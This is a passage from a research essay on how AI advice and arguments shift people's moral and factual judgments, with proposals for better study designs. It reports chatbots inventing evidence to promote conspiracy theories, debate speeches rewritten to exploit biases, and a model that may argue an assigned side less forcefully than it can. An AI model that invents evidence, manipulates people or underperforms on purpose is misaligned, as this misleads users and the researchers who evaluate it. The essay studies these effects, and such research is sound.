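Advice without reasons moved answers 6.94 points towards the selfish option it recommended, while advice with absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points away from that option. Advice with good reasons did not move answers detectably further than advice alone. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and stop when they notice something wrong with it.

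The reasons could still have had a sizable effect, even though the good-reasons group did not move detectably further than the no-reasons group. Answers in the two groups combined fell 8.4 points, from 25.3 to 16.9. Since the no-reasons group moved by 6.94, the good-reasons group must have moved by about 10 if the groups were equal in size. The reasons may thus have added about 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 7. At the top of that range, they would have doubled the effect of the advice.

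The bare advice also hinted at its reasons. It recommended selling the laptop "for more money", which is the main reason for doing so, and the retelling called the online price a new opportunity. Many everyday verdicts make their reasons obvious in this way. Someone who hears "sell it online" can see why at once, without an explanation of the benefits of an extra $100.

The experiments also never tested a bare verdict from the chatbot that had recommended potted plants. The second experiment varied the adviser's record but always gave reasons, while the third varied the reasons but always used the useful adviser. People may check an adviser's record only when they have no reasons to judge, which would be a sensible way to defer. If the useless chatbot's bare verdict moved people as much as the useful one's, their deference would be much harder to defend in Sliwa's way.

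### An experiment in which reasons mattered

A smaller study from June 2026 suggests the opposite. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 trolley-type dilemmas. A control group answered without influence. Others first heard answers from four supposed fellow participants, from an AI, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of moral justification. The supposed AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, played by a hidden operator. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what most people consider right.

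The researchers measured conformity as a distance, so lower scores mean more conformity. The score was 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that didn't, a large difference (0.80 standard deviations). The score for the human majority was 1.12, not significantly different from that for the AI that gave reasons.

The paper's description of the score is hard to follow, though. Venerina and colleagues say they measured the distance from "predicted" answers, which they took from the control group. Taken literally, this would mean that the people who answered most like the uninfluenced group had conformed most, yet elsewhere they define conformity as agreeing with the AI or the majority. They also say the scripted answers followed moral rules rather than weighing lives against each other, but one sample justification supports an option because it "preserves more lives". The result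 is fair evidence that reasons changed people's answers, but it is less certain that the reasons moved them towards the AI.

If the reasons did make a difference, the two earlier studies can still be right. Krügel and Landes and their colleagues gave defensible advice on questions where people could see a case for either side. Venerina and colleagues had their AI give a series of odd answers. In interviews, people who heard those answers without reasons called the AI a soulless machine or guessed its training was unfinished. A reason may make little difference to a verdict people already find plausible, but a large difference to one that would otherwise sound like a malfunction.

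People who heard the reasons were more likely to describe the AI as knowledgeable about ethics. One said it had all the moral norms "uploaded into him". Reasons can thus increase deference by making the AI seem more knowledgeable. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020) similarly reports that, in a task with correct answers, people trusted an AI more when it explained its recommendations. Whether or not reasoned and bare advice differ in their effects, then, the comparison alone does not prove whether people weighed the reasons.

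### Other explanations for a missing effect of reasons

A study can find equal persuasion with and without reasons even when reasons alone move some people. In the invented population, reasons alone moved 7% of people, but a study of ordinary size would not distinguish the resulting figures of 68% and 70%. Landes and colleagues treat equal persuasion as a sign of deference, which is a natural reading but may overlook the people whom reasons alone would move.

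This can happen when the verdict prompts people to find the reasons themselves. A dog owner who reads only "it is wrong" may wonder why, remember the chewed door frame and change her mind. By Howell's definition she hasn't deferred, because her memory of the door frame now sustains her belief. Miller (2023) makes a related point about decision aids in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* A recommendation that differs from a person's own view may make her reconsider, even though it gives her no further help in doing so.

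People who receive an AI recommendation may also process the explanation only superficially, a concern that *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites. If so, they would defer when they see a verdict but might respond to the same reasons without one. The paper proposes explanations that set out why the AI recommends its option rather than the one the person would probably have chosen. For the dog owner, that could mean explaining why a long walk before work doesn't make up for the eight hours that follow.

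Krügel and colleagues suggest another reason people may follow advice, which is to escape a dilemma. Researchers could test this by giving some people a recommendation chosen by coin toss and telling them so. Suppose the AI's bare verdict moves people by 13 points and the coin's moves them by 4. Since people don't trust a coin toss to find the right answer, the 4 points would have to come from relief at having an answer or from thinking harder about the option the coin picked. Deference to the AI would then account for at most 9 of the 13 points.

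Finally, the reasons may have been poor. Landes and colleagues used a single passage per dilemma and direction, and people already know the reasons for selling a laptop at a higher price. A null result for those four sentences is weak evidence that an argument containing a fact people didn't know would also have no effect.

### What people say about their own reasons

Simply asking people whether the advice changed their answer may not detect its influence. In their third experiment, Landes and colleagues asked participants whether they would have answered the same way regardless of AdviceAI's recommendation. Responses did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.938), even though bare advice had moved people one way and absurd reasons the other.

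This is weaker evidence that people misreport the advice's influence than it first appears, because the two shifts were almost exactly the same size. People who reported accurately how much the advice had affected them could have given the same average response in both groups. Stronger evidence comes from another question, on which people who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer, even though they had not moved detectably further than those who read none.

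The clearest evidence comes from an earlier trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of participants said the statements they had read did not influence them, although their answers tended to agree with those statements. Some of the 80% were surely right, since advice can't change the mind of someone who already agrees with it. But SciTechDaily reports that participants also said what they would have answered without the advice, and these answers leaned towards the advice too.

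Random assignment means that people who got opposite advice should have held similar views beforehand. If they now give different accounts of what they would have thought without it, the advice has changed those accounts. People were in effect reporting their own Y(0), but because the AI had influenced those reports, even sincere ones can't replace a comparison group.

### Studies that give only reasons

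None of the studies by Krügel, Landes, Venerina and their colleagues had a group that saw reasons without a verdict. Researchers studying decision aids have come closer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran a nutrition experiment in which the AI supplied an explanation, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and let people decide for themselves. They got the idea from research on navigation aids. When people get the information they need but aren't told where to turn, they process it actively and learn the route.

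*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision aids for medical emergencies, summarises research on AI explanations given with and without recommendations. People who saw only explanations learned more about nutrition than people who had no AI support. They also appeared to engage more deeply with the AI's output than people who also saw a recommendation, whether the recommendation came before or after their first decision. This fits the idea that people may pay less attention to reasons when a verdict accompanies them.

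Learning here means that people later did better on their own, which resembles the ability to apply reasons to a new case that Hills describes. But nutrition questions have correct answers, and a fact about avocados nearly settles which meal has more fat. The fact that a dog barks when left alone doesn't settle whether its owner is wrong to leave it, because she still has to weigh the barking against her need to earn a living. Reasons alone might therefore change people's answers to moral questions less, or change them in both directions.

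Miller argues more generally for aids that help people examine their own hypotheses instead of giving them a recommendation. Landes and colleagues mention that some philosophers have proposed something similar for morality, artificial advisers that would question users about their views in Socratic dialogue. A dog owner might have to say what her dog does between nine and five, and whether she would accept the same life for a child. If she then changed her mind, it would be hard to say that she had deferred to the adviser, because it would not have given her a verdict.

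### Keeping the verdict out of the reasons

In a reasons-only group, participants can often guess the verdict. Anyone who reads three paragraphs about distressed dogs will suspect that the AI disapproves of leaving them alone, and may then defer to that view. Researchers can check this by asking participants at the end what they think the AI's verdict is. If 80% guess correctly, the group is closer than its name suggests to one that saw both the reasons and the verdict.

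Researchers need to hide whether the AI *endorses* the conclusion. They can't also hide where the reasons point, since drawing the conclusion from them is part of what Hills means by understanding. They could truthfully tell everyone who reads the reasons that they instructed the AI to write for that side, so readers can't infer the AI's own view from the text. People who get both the reasons and the verdict would read the same text with the same notice, and the only difference would be one extra line at the end: "Asked separately for its own view, the AI said that this is wrong."

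Readers who know from the notice that the AI was writing on instruction may resist its case more, so reasons might look weaker than they are in an ordinary chat. This effect would apply to both groups, however, so the comparison between them remains fair.

Researchers could also replace the argument with a list of facts, such as how long dogs can be alone before most of them show distress. Readers would still have to take the AI's word for the facts. Howell calls this empirical deference and sees no problem with it, since people rely on vets for the same kind of information, but it is still influence. Adding facts that support the opposite verdict would make the AI's verdict harder to guess, but it would also change the argument the study set out to test.

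Socratic questions can also reveal the AI's verdict, as in "Have you thought about how she feels when you shut the door?" To measure this, researchers could show the AI's questions, without the user's answers, to people outside the study and ask them to guess its verdict. If they guess no better than chance, the questions probably don't reveal it.

A cheaper method is to give each participant the reasons, ask for a judgment, then reveal the verdict and ask again. Designers of decision aids already delay recommendations to make people think before they see the answer. As with any baseline question, people may stick to their first answer, which would make the verdict look less influential than it is. Researchers could measure this effect by adding a separate group that sees the reasons and verdict together.

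### Finding out what keeps a judgment in place

Even comparing all four groups shows only what *changed* people's judgments. For Howell, deference also depends on what sustains those judgments, and the abilities that Hills lists suggest a way to find this out. After the dog question, researchers could ask about a dog that has a second dog for company while its owner is away just as long, and about a tortoise. Someone who thinks the original dog suffers from loneliness has grounds for treating these cases differently, while someone who knows only that the AI said "wrong" has to guess or rely on what she already knew about animals. If people who saw the reasons distinguish the cases better than people who saw only the verdict, they have learned something from the reasons that they can apply to new cases.

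That test can overestimate understanding, because people are good at finding reasons for a view they have already adopted because someone else endorsed it. Removing the AI's endorsement is a more direct test. Language models sometimes give different answers to the same moral question, so researchers could collect an opposite verdict from the same AI and show it to a random half of participants after their first judgment. If agreement in the verdict-only group falls from 68% to 58% among those who see the opposite verdict and stays at 68% among the rest, then 10 of the 13 percentage points the first verdict added depended on the AI's endorsement. If agreement barely changes among people who saw only the reasons, their view probably doesn't depend on that endorsement.

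A careful person might lose some confidence on learning that the AI had changed its answer, even if she had good reasons of her own. Others may keep a judgment after losing their only support for it. The 10 points would therefore be a rough estimate, but one based on how people respond when the AI's authority is removed, which they seem unable to report themselves.

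## Strong arguments on both sides, in balanced order

A dog owner may weigh an AI's reasons carefully and keep her new view even after learning that the AI has changed its answer. But she might have been just as convinced if the AI had argued that leaving the dog alone is acceptable. Her agreement would then be little evidence of which verdict is better, because it would depend on which case she heard. To check for this, researchers can have the AI argue for both verdicts as well as it can.

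Researchers can give the AI's case for each side to a different group, which measures how far the AI can move people in each direction. Or they can give everyone both cases, which shows where people settle once they can compare the two and is closer to measuring what they endorse.

### Arguing each verdict to a different group

In the year-long dog study, 55% of the unexposed group agreed with the AI's verdict. The AI's argument for that verdict raised agreement to 70%, and its argument for the opposite verdict lowered agreement to 35%.

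Asymmetry = 15 − 20 = −5 points

If the verdict had better reasons than its rival and people responded to them, the asymmetry should be positive. Here it is slightly negative, so the AI-induced rise in agreement from 55% to 70% does not support the verdict. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −17 to 7 points for 400 people in each group. Any error in the unexposed group's 55% counts twice, because it makes one pull look smaller and the other larger.

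The answer also depends on how researchers measure persuasion. The case for the verdict persuaded a third of the people who would otherwise have disagreed. The case against it had a larger group to persuade, the 55% who would otherwise have agreed, and persuaded 36% of them (20/55). By this measure the two cases are almost equally persuasive, assuming nobody reacts against the arguments. Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the data.

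A study without an unexposed group can measure only the difference between the two sides. The footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues had no such group, and its difference was 35 points.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

A large test of this design concerns facts rather than morals. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) analyses four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale took part, so everyone's belief could rise or fall. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, at random. The experiments had no unexposed group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated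 chat.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary version, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the chatbot could invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive in both directions. In the first experiment, the effects differed by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0), so any average advantage for either side was probably small.

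Large changes were less even. In that experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues infer that the chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and persuaded a smaller number to give theirs up more fully. The limits of the scale may explain part of this difference. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. Because starting ratings averaged 55, more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

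The instruction to be accurate made the biggest difference. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the chatbot's arguments for the theories, and those arguments lost more than half of their persuasive effect, while the arguments against lost little. Part of the loss arose because the chatbot failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, it still had only 64% of the ordinary version's effect. The persuasion that remained came largely from true statements that the chatbot selected and arranged to mislead.

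The fourth experiment used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved belief by 16 to 25 points in whichever direction they argued. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. The averages alone might therefore make false theories look hard to defend. A model could also refuse to defend an unpopular moral verdict, or argue for it less forcefully than it could, so researchers need to check the transcripts.

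Participants in that experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the chat. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. The case for the theory had much less effect. With the three models that usually obeyed, the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, which chance could explain. The chatbots had moved private belief about equally in both directions, so people seem to have been more cautious about repeating a dubious claim than about believing it. If an AI persuades someone that leaving the dog is fine, she may also keep quiet about it, and a study that counts only public statements would miss the change in her belief.

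### Moral questions have no answer key

Costello and colleagues could check their participants' theories against the facts, and an automated fact-check classed 91% as false. Equal pulls therefore meant that the AI didn't need the truth on its side. There is no agreed list of true and false verdicts about dogs. Equal pulls on the dog question would still show that agreement after hearing the AI's case is weak evidence for its verdict, but not whether the AI can argue people into anything or the question has good reasons on both sides.

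The results are harder to interpret when the two arguments move people by different amounts. Suppose the case for "wrong" moves people by 15 points and the case for "acceptable" by 5. The test can't show whether there are better reasons for "wrong," the AI is better at arguing for it, or people find it more respectable to condemn a neglectful owner than to excuse one.

The accuracy instruction carries over better, because moral arguments contain factual claims. Researchers could fact-check both cases about the dog, then test each with and without its false statements. If the case for "acceptable" becomes much less persuasive when they delete an invented study of how contentedly dogs sleep, then most of its effect came from a falsehood, whichever verdict is right. This test won't detect a case that misleads with true statements.

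Experiments on political persuasion provide evidence about questions that depend more on values. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments by Argyle and colleagues with nearly 3,700 US adults. The researchers recorded each person's opinion on immigration or the school curriculum, then had an AI argue against it. Opinions moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side, and a single written paragraph worked as well as a six-turn debate. These shifts are much smaller than those for conspiracy theories, perhaps because Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were unsure. The average combines people the AI pushed in opposite directions, so it can't show whether one direction was easier.

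### When everyone hears both sides

Political scientists found the limits of one-sided tests before chatbots existed. They studied framing, which is how opinion changes when a politician presents rainforest protection, for instance, as a matter of indigenous rights rather than of the environment. Most experiments showed people one frame or none, and found large effects. Critics replied that this exaggerates the power of framing, since people in a democracy usually hear rival frames. To test competing frames, these critics wrote a strong and a weak one for each side of an issue. The same objection applies to studies of AI influence. Someone who hears a chatbot's case against leaving a dog alone will probably also hear from a friend who works full time and has a happy dog.

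AI safety researchers have built two-sided tests for a different purpose. They hope to help people supervise models with more knowledge than they have. In AI debate, two models give arguments for opposite answers, and a person judges which answer is right. The method relies on the idea that a lie should be harder to defend than to expose. Experiments often compare debate with a single AI adviser that gives arguments for one answer, right or wrong.

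*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged only one debate or adviser. The table shows how often people chose the correct answer.

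| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided debate, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Two-sided debate, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser, Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy improved in both studies with debate but not with a single adviser. The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so regression to the mean may explain part of its rise. The reported percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and the difference between the groups' final scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24 points.

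The study by Rahman and colleagues also tests one-sided persuasion, using a single adviser and questions with known answers. When the adviser correctly opposed someone's first answer, 75% of final answers were right. When it wrongly opposed a correct first answer, people abandoned that answer 51% of the time. Correct advice therefore had an advantage, perhaps because the researchers gave the models reference sources to argue from, whereas Costello and colleagues let theirs invent evidence. Still, an adviser that persuaded people to abandon about half the correct answers it opposed is a poor guide to which answers are correct. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of sessions with an adviser ended with a correct answer turned wrong, compared with 9% of debates.

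Skilful presentation can sway people even when they hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example with professional-sounding jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though the other side could reply. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

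Researchers can't score people for accuracy in a moral study, but they can recruit from opposing camps, as Rahman and colleagues did. Suppose they give both cases to people who think leaving the dog is wrong and to people who think it is acceptable. If both camps move towards "wrong", and move further than comparable people who only answer the question twice, that is better evidence for the verdict than a rise that comes entirely from one camp. The movement would still be AI influence, because the AI wrote both cases.

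### Making the two sides equally strong

Either design can mislead if one case is stronger only because of how it was prepared. Researchers can try to prevent this by matching the cases on length, blind-rated quality, or persuasiveness in a pilot study. They can also let each side's supporters choose its best case.

Length is the easiest feature to match. Carro and colleagues limited each turn of their 2026 debates to 100 words. This is probably worth doing, because in the detective study a longer case with an extra supporting reason gained about 11 points, though the interval ran from −1 to 22. But a word limit can favour the side whose point takes fewer words to make. For example, it takes a paragraph to explain why a dog's howling needn't mean distress, but only five words to say "The dog howls all day".

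Blind ratings come closer to measuring strength. Readers who don't know who wrote the arguments score them for quality, and researchers revise the arguments until the two sides' scores match. People tend to rate arguments for their own view more highly, so the panel should include equal numbers from each side. A bigger problem is that arguments with higher ratings don't always persuade more. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), although both sets changed belief by about the same amount.

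In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral and other subjective questions, several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. All four did better when they argued for their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against that model's view, it rated the arguments against as clearer and more relevant. A researcher who equalised those ratings would have weakened the arguments that were already less persuasive.

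If human judges respond as the AI judge did, an AI that writes both cases about the dog will write a more persuasive one for its own verdict, and researchers may mistake its skill for the verdict's merit. No people judged these debates, so it is uncertain whether they would respond that way. The AI judge chose the same side of a given question in roughly 80% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing. If it already favored the same moral positions as the debaters, that may be why they won when arguing for those positions.

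Researchers could guard against the problem by using two models that disagree about the dog and having each argue both sides. The table gives invented results, measured in points moved towards the side the model argued for.

| | Case for "wrong" | Case for "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Model that thinks it is wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Model that thinks it is acceptable | 11 | 16 |

Average pull of the case for "wrong" = (15 + 11) ÷ 2 = 13 points

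Average pull of the case for "acceptable" = (12 + 16) ÷ 2 = 14 points

Advantage of arguing for one's own view = (15 + 16) ÷ 2 − (12 + 11) ÷ 2 = 4 points

"Wrong" would appear to lead by 3 points with only the first model, but it trails by 1 point when both are used. Finding two capable models that disagree is difficult, and may be impossible on some moral questions.

Matching the two cases on measured persuasion can erase the difference the study is meant to detect, though it looks more rigorous than matching on length or ratings. Researchers try the cases on a small sample and edit them until each moves people equally far. Suppose the best case for "wrong" moves pilot readers by 15 points and the best case for "acceptable" moves them by 5, because the first has better reasons. To match them, the researchers cut the passage about dogs that pace and howl for hours, and now each case moves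 people by 5 points. They get the same result in the main study and conclude that an AI can argue people into either verdict equally well, even though their editing guaranteed that result.

This kind of matching is still useful when researchers are testing something else, such as whether an AI label changes the effect of equally persuasive texts. Researchers can also match the advocates instead of the arguments. They could pilot several models on twenty unrelated questions, pick two that persuade equally well on average, and leave their cases about the dog unedited. A difference between the sides is then less likely to come from one model being better at arguing in general.

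The last method lets supporters of each verdict choose the best case for it, perhaps from a large pool of AI drafts that they can revise. This prevents researchers from presenting a weak version of a view they dislike. Supporters may choose the case that convinces them rather than one that would convince others, so researchers should show them how undecided readers responded to each draft. Both sides then look for the most persuasive case under the same rules, and nobody weakens the stronger case.

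For a study of endorsement, this is the best of the four methods, though it doesn't make the two cases equally strong. Any remaining difference may lie in the reasons themselves, which is what the study is meant to detect. Researchers can combine it with a word limit and a fact-check. They can also borrow the weak frames from political science and pair each side's best case with a poor case for the other. If agreement changes a lot when one case gets worse, the result depends heavily on how well someone prepared the arguments.

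### Which case comes last

When people read two cases in sequence, it's hard to predict whether the first or the second will have an advantage. In the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings when that speaker could see and answer the first one's latest argument. Human judges of the detective debates seemed to favour the first speaker instead. They named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second.

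That second result shows why counterbalancing has to happen within each question. Liu and colleagues used four mystery stories, and the side with the right answer always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If the first two stories were easier, accuracy would differ in the same way without any effect of order. Reversing the speakers within each story would have separated the two explanations.

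In the dog study, suppose another group reads both the AI's case for its own verdict and an equally well-prepared case against it. The researchers randomize the order. Of the people who read the AI's case last, 64% agree with its verdict, compared with 52% of those who read it first.

Balanced estimate = (64 + 52) ÷ 2 = 58%

Order effect = 64 − 52 = 12 points

Averaged across the two orders, agreement among people who heard both cases was 3 points higher than the unexposed group's 55%. Researchers who always put the AI's case last would have reported a rise of 9 points, and those who always put it first, a fall of 3. With 400 people in each order and 400 in the unexposed group, the 12-point difference between orders has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19 points, and the 3-point rise has one of about −3 to 9. The study would show that order matters, but not that hearing both cases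 changed overall agreement.

The analysis must give the two orders equal weight. If 300 people read the AI's case last and only 100 read it first, pooling everyone gives 61%, whereas averaging the two groups' percentages gives 58%.

The balanced estimate may differ from the level of agreement researchers would find if order had no effect. For example, if coming last helps the AI's case by 8 points but the opposing case by only 4, agreement without an order effect would be 56%. Researchers could check by showing a third group the cases side by side and varying which is on the left. The balanced estimate may also not describe ordinary life. People who ask a chatbot about their dog and only later hear objections from friends are closer to the group at 52%.

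The order of the moral questions matters as well as the order of the arguments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that professional philosophers' judgments of moral scenarios depended on which scenario they saw first, about as much as other people's did. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect, using 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: flipping a switch to divert it towards one person, and pushing a man into its path.

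When the switch came first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push came first. People judged the push harshly in either order, but they judged the switch more harshly if they had just thought about the push. The effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers than among the others. Making people wait 15 seconds and asking them to consider different versions of the scenario didn't reduce the effect either, although they took about twice as long to answer. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the finding about philosophers.

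The evidence is less consistent for general principles. In the 2012 study, the order of the scenarios also affected whether philosophers later accepted principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In the larger study, the order made no detectable difference, with 59% of philosophers accepting the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other.

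A study that asks about a dog, a parrot and a tortoise should spread its participants evenly over the six possible orders. Otherwise, people's views on the dog may partly reflect what they have just decided about the parrot. Researchers can't avoid these order effects by recruiting ethicists or telling people to think harder.

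## Asking again weeks or months later

People usually give their answer a few minutes after reading the arguments about the dog. A dog owner may then agree with a chatbot mainly because contradicting it would feel rude, because she still remembers its best line about howling, or because she has followed its reasoning for ten minutes without a chance to step back from it. Researchers can test these explanations by asking her again weeks later, when she has forgotten the wording and talked to other people.

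If a participant still agrees with the AI weeks or months later, her agreement has outlasted the conversation, but the AI may still be its only cause. If she has dropped the verdict, she may have thought better of it or forgotten a good reason for it.

### Twenty dilemmas, three times

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a delayed test of AI's moral influence. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one arguing from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences. In the first of two preregistered studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with a randomly assigned chatbot, judging each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas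 once more, alone.

The researchers scored the answers by process dissociation, which estimates how much each kind of thinking contributes to a person's judgments. Counting rejected acts can't do this, because someone may reject a harmful act on principle or because it does too little good. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so it is acceptable under one theory but not the other. In the other ten, a similar act brings less benefit and is unacceptable under both. In an invented example, a vet tests a painful drug on healthy dogs. In one version, the drug could end an epidemic that is killing thousands of other dogs, and in the other, it would make dogs' coats shinier.

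Suppose someone rejects 9 of the 10 acts with little benefit and 5 of the 10 with a large one. Then:

Utilitarian score = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

Deontological score = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.83

A participant's utilitarian score is how much more often she rejects harm when it brings little benefit than when it brings a large one. If the difference is 40 percentage points, the method treats the other 60% of her judgments as not decided by consequences, and her deontological score is the share of those in which she rejects the harm. Someone who accepts every act with a large benefit and rejects all the others has a utilitarian score of 100%, which leaves no judgments for calculating a deontological score. Lyu and colleagues excluded one participant for this reason.

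Right after the chats, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than those who had talked to the utilitarian one, who scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarianism. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, though the deontological gap had shrunk by about two-fifths.

They also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer than deontological ones, because only the deontological group's decline was statistically significant. But chance could easily explain the small difference between the two groups' declines. On the study's standardised scale, the deontological group's deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian group's utilitarian score fell by 0.16.

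This study had no unexposed group, so it can't show how far either chatbot moved people. But each chatbot left the score it wasn't promoting roughly unchanged, which is some evidence that answering the same questions repeatedly didn't raise scores by itself, since repetition should have raised both.

Participants also saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so someone who remembered deciding that the vet was wrong could repeat that verdict without having adopted any principle. Lyu and colleagues argue that a two-week gap limits the effect of memory and that the lasting shift shows people had internalised the arguments, but using 20 new dilemmas at the final session would have avoided the problem.

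### From dilemmas to policies

The second study added a group that judged the dilemmas alone, but it did not retest participants later. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to this group, the deontological chatbot, or the utilitarian chatbot. Compared with people who worked alone, the deontological chatbot's users scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot's users scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism and about the same on deontology.

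Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including freedom of choice on abortion, the death penalty and a ban on most private gun ownership. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the chatbots' effects on people's moral scores had in turn changed these ratings. The deontological chatbot, through its effect on deontological scores, reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11, mostly by 0.2 to 0.5 points on seven-point scales. The rise in utilitarian scores had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. Since the list includes both left-wing and right-wing causes, the researchers suggest that deontological thinking made people reluctant to approve any change that might break a moral rule.

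This evidence is weaker than the comparison of moral scores. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but how deontological they became was not random, so people with high scores may have disliked the policies for other reasons. They also rated the policies in the same session as the chats, so the effect on policy views might not have lasted two weeks, even if the moral shift did.

### How much remains

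Researchers have followed people for longer on political questions. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o argue for transgender rights in about six exchanges adapted to each person's moral values, then asked participants again a week later. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) had the same model argue for a middle position on American support for Ukraine and asked again about a month later. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) used the older GPT-3.5 to argue for legal kidney markets and followed people for 18 weeks. The longest wait, five to ten months, was in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments compared AI with human persuaders on UK policies.

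| Study | Wait | Effect at first | Effect at the last follow-up | Participants lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | 1 week | 3.9 points of warmth on a 100-point scale | 1.7 points | 63% with AI, 57% without |
| Lyu and colleagues, first study | 2 weeks | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations | 0.53 and 0.73 | 21% |
| Walter | About 1 month | 0.39 points towards the middle of a 7-point scale | Still statistically significant | 30% |
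| Sheen | 18 weeks | 0.56 points on a 9-point scale | 0.32 points | 45% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale | 1.9 points | About 31% |

Sheen's figures show how far the AI groups moved from their own starting point. The others compare groups with each other.

Effects fade at different rates. More than half of the gain in warmth towards transgender people disappeared within a week, while more than half of the shift on moral dilemmas remained after two weeks. The dilemma shifts may have lasted longer because participants had twenty discussions rather than one. People also hear little about trolley problems between surveys, whereas transgender rights were a prominent election issue when Crabtree and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2024.

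Even within that experiment, the results depend on the question. After adjustments, the effect on agreement with statements about transgender rights was 0.09 standard deviations both immediately and a week later. The later estimate was no longer statistically significant, mainly because fewer than half as many people answered, so it doesn't show that the effect had disappeared.

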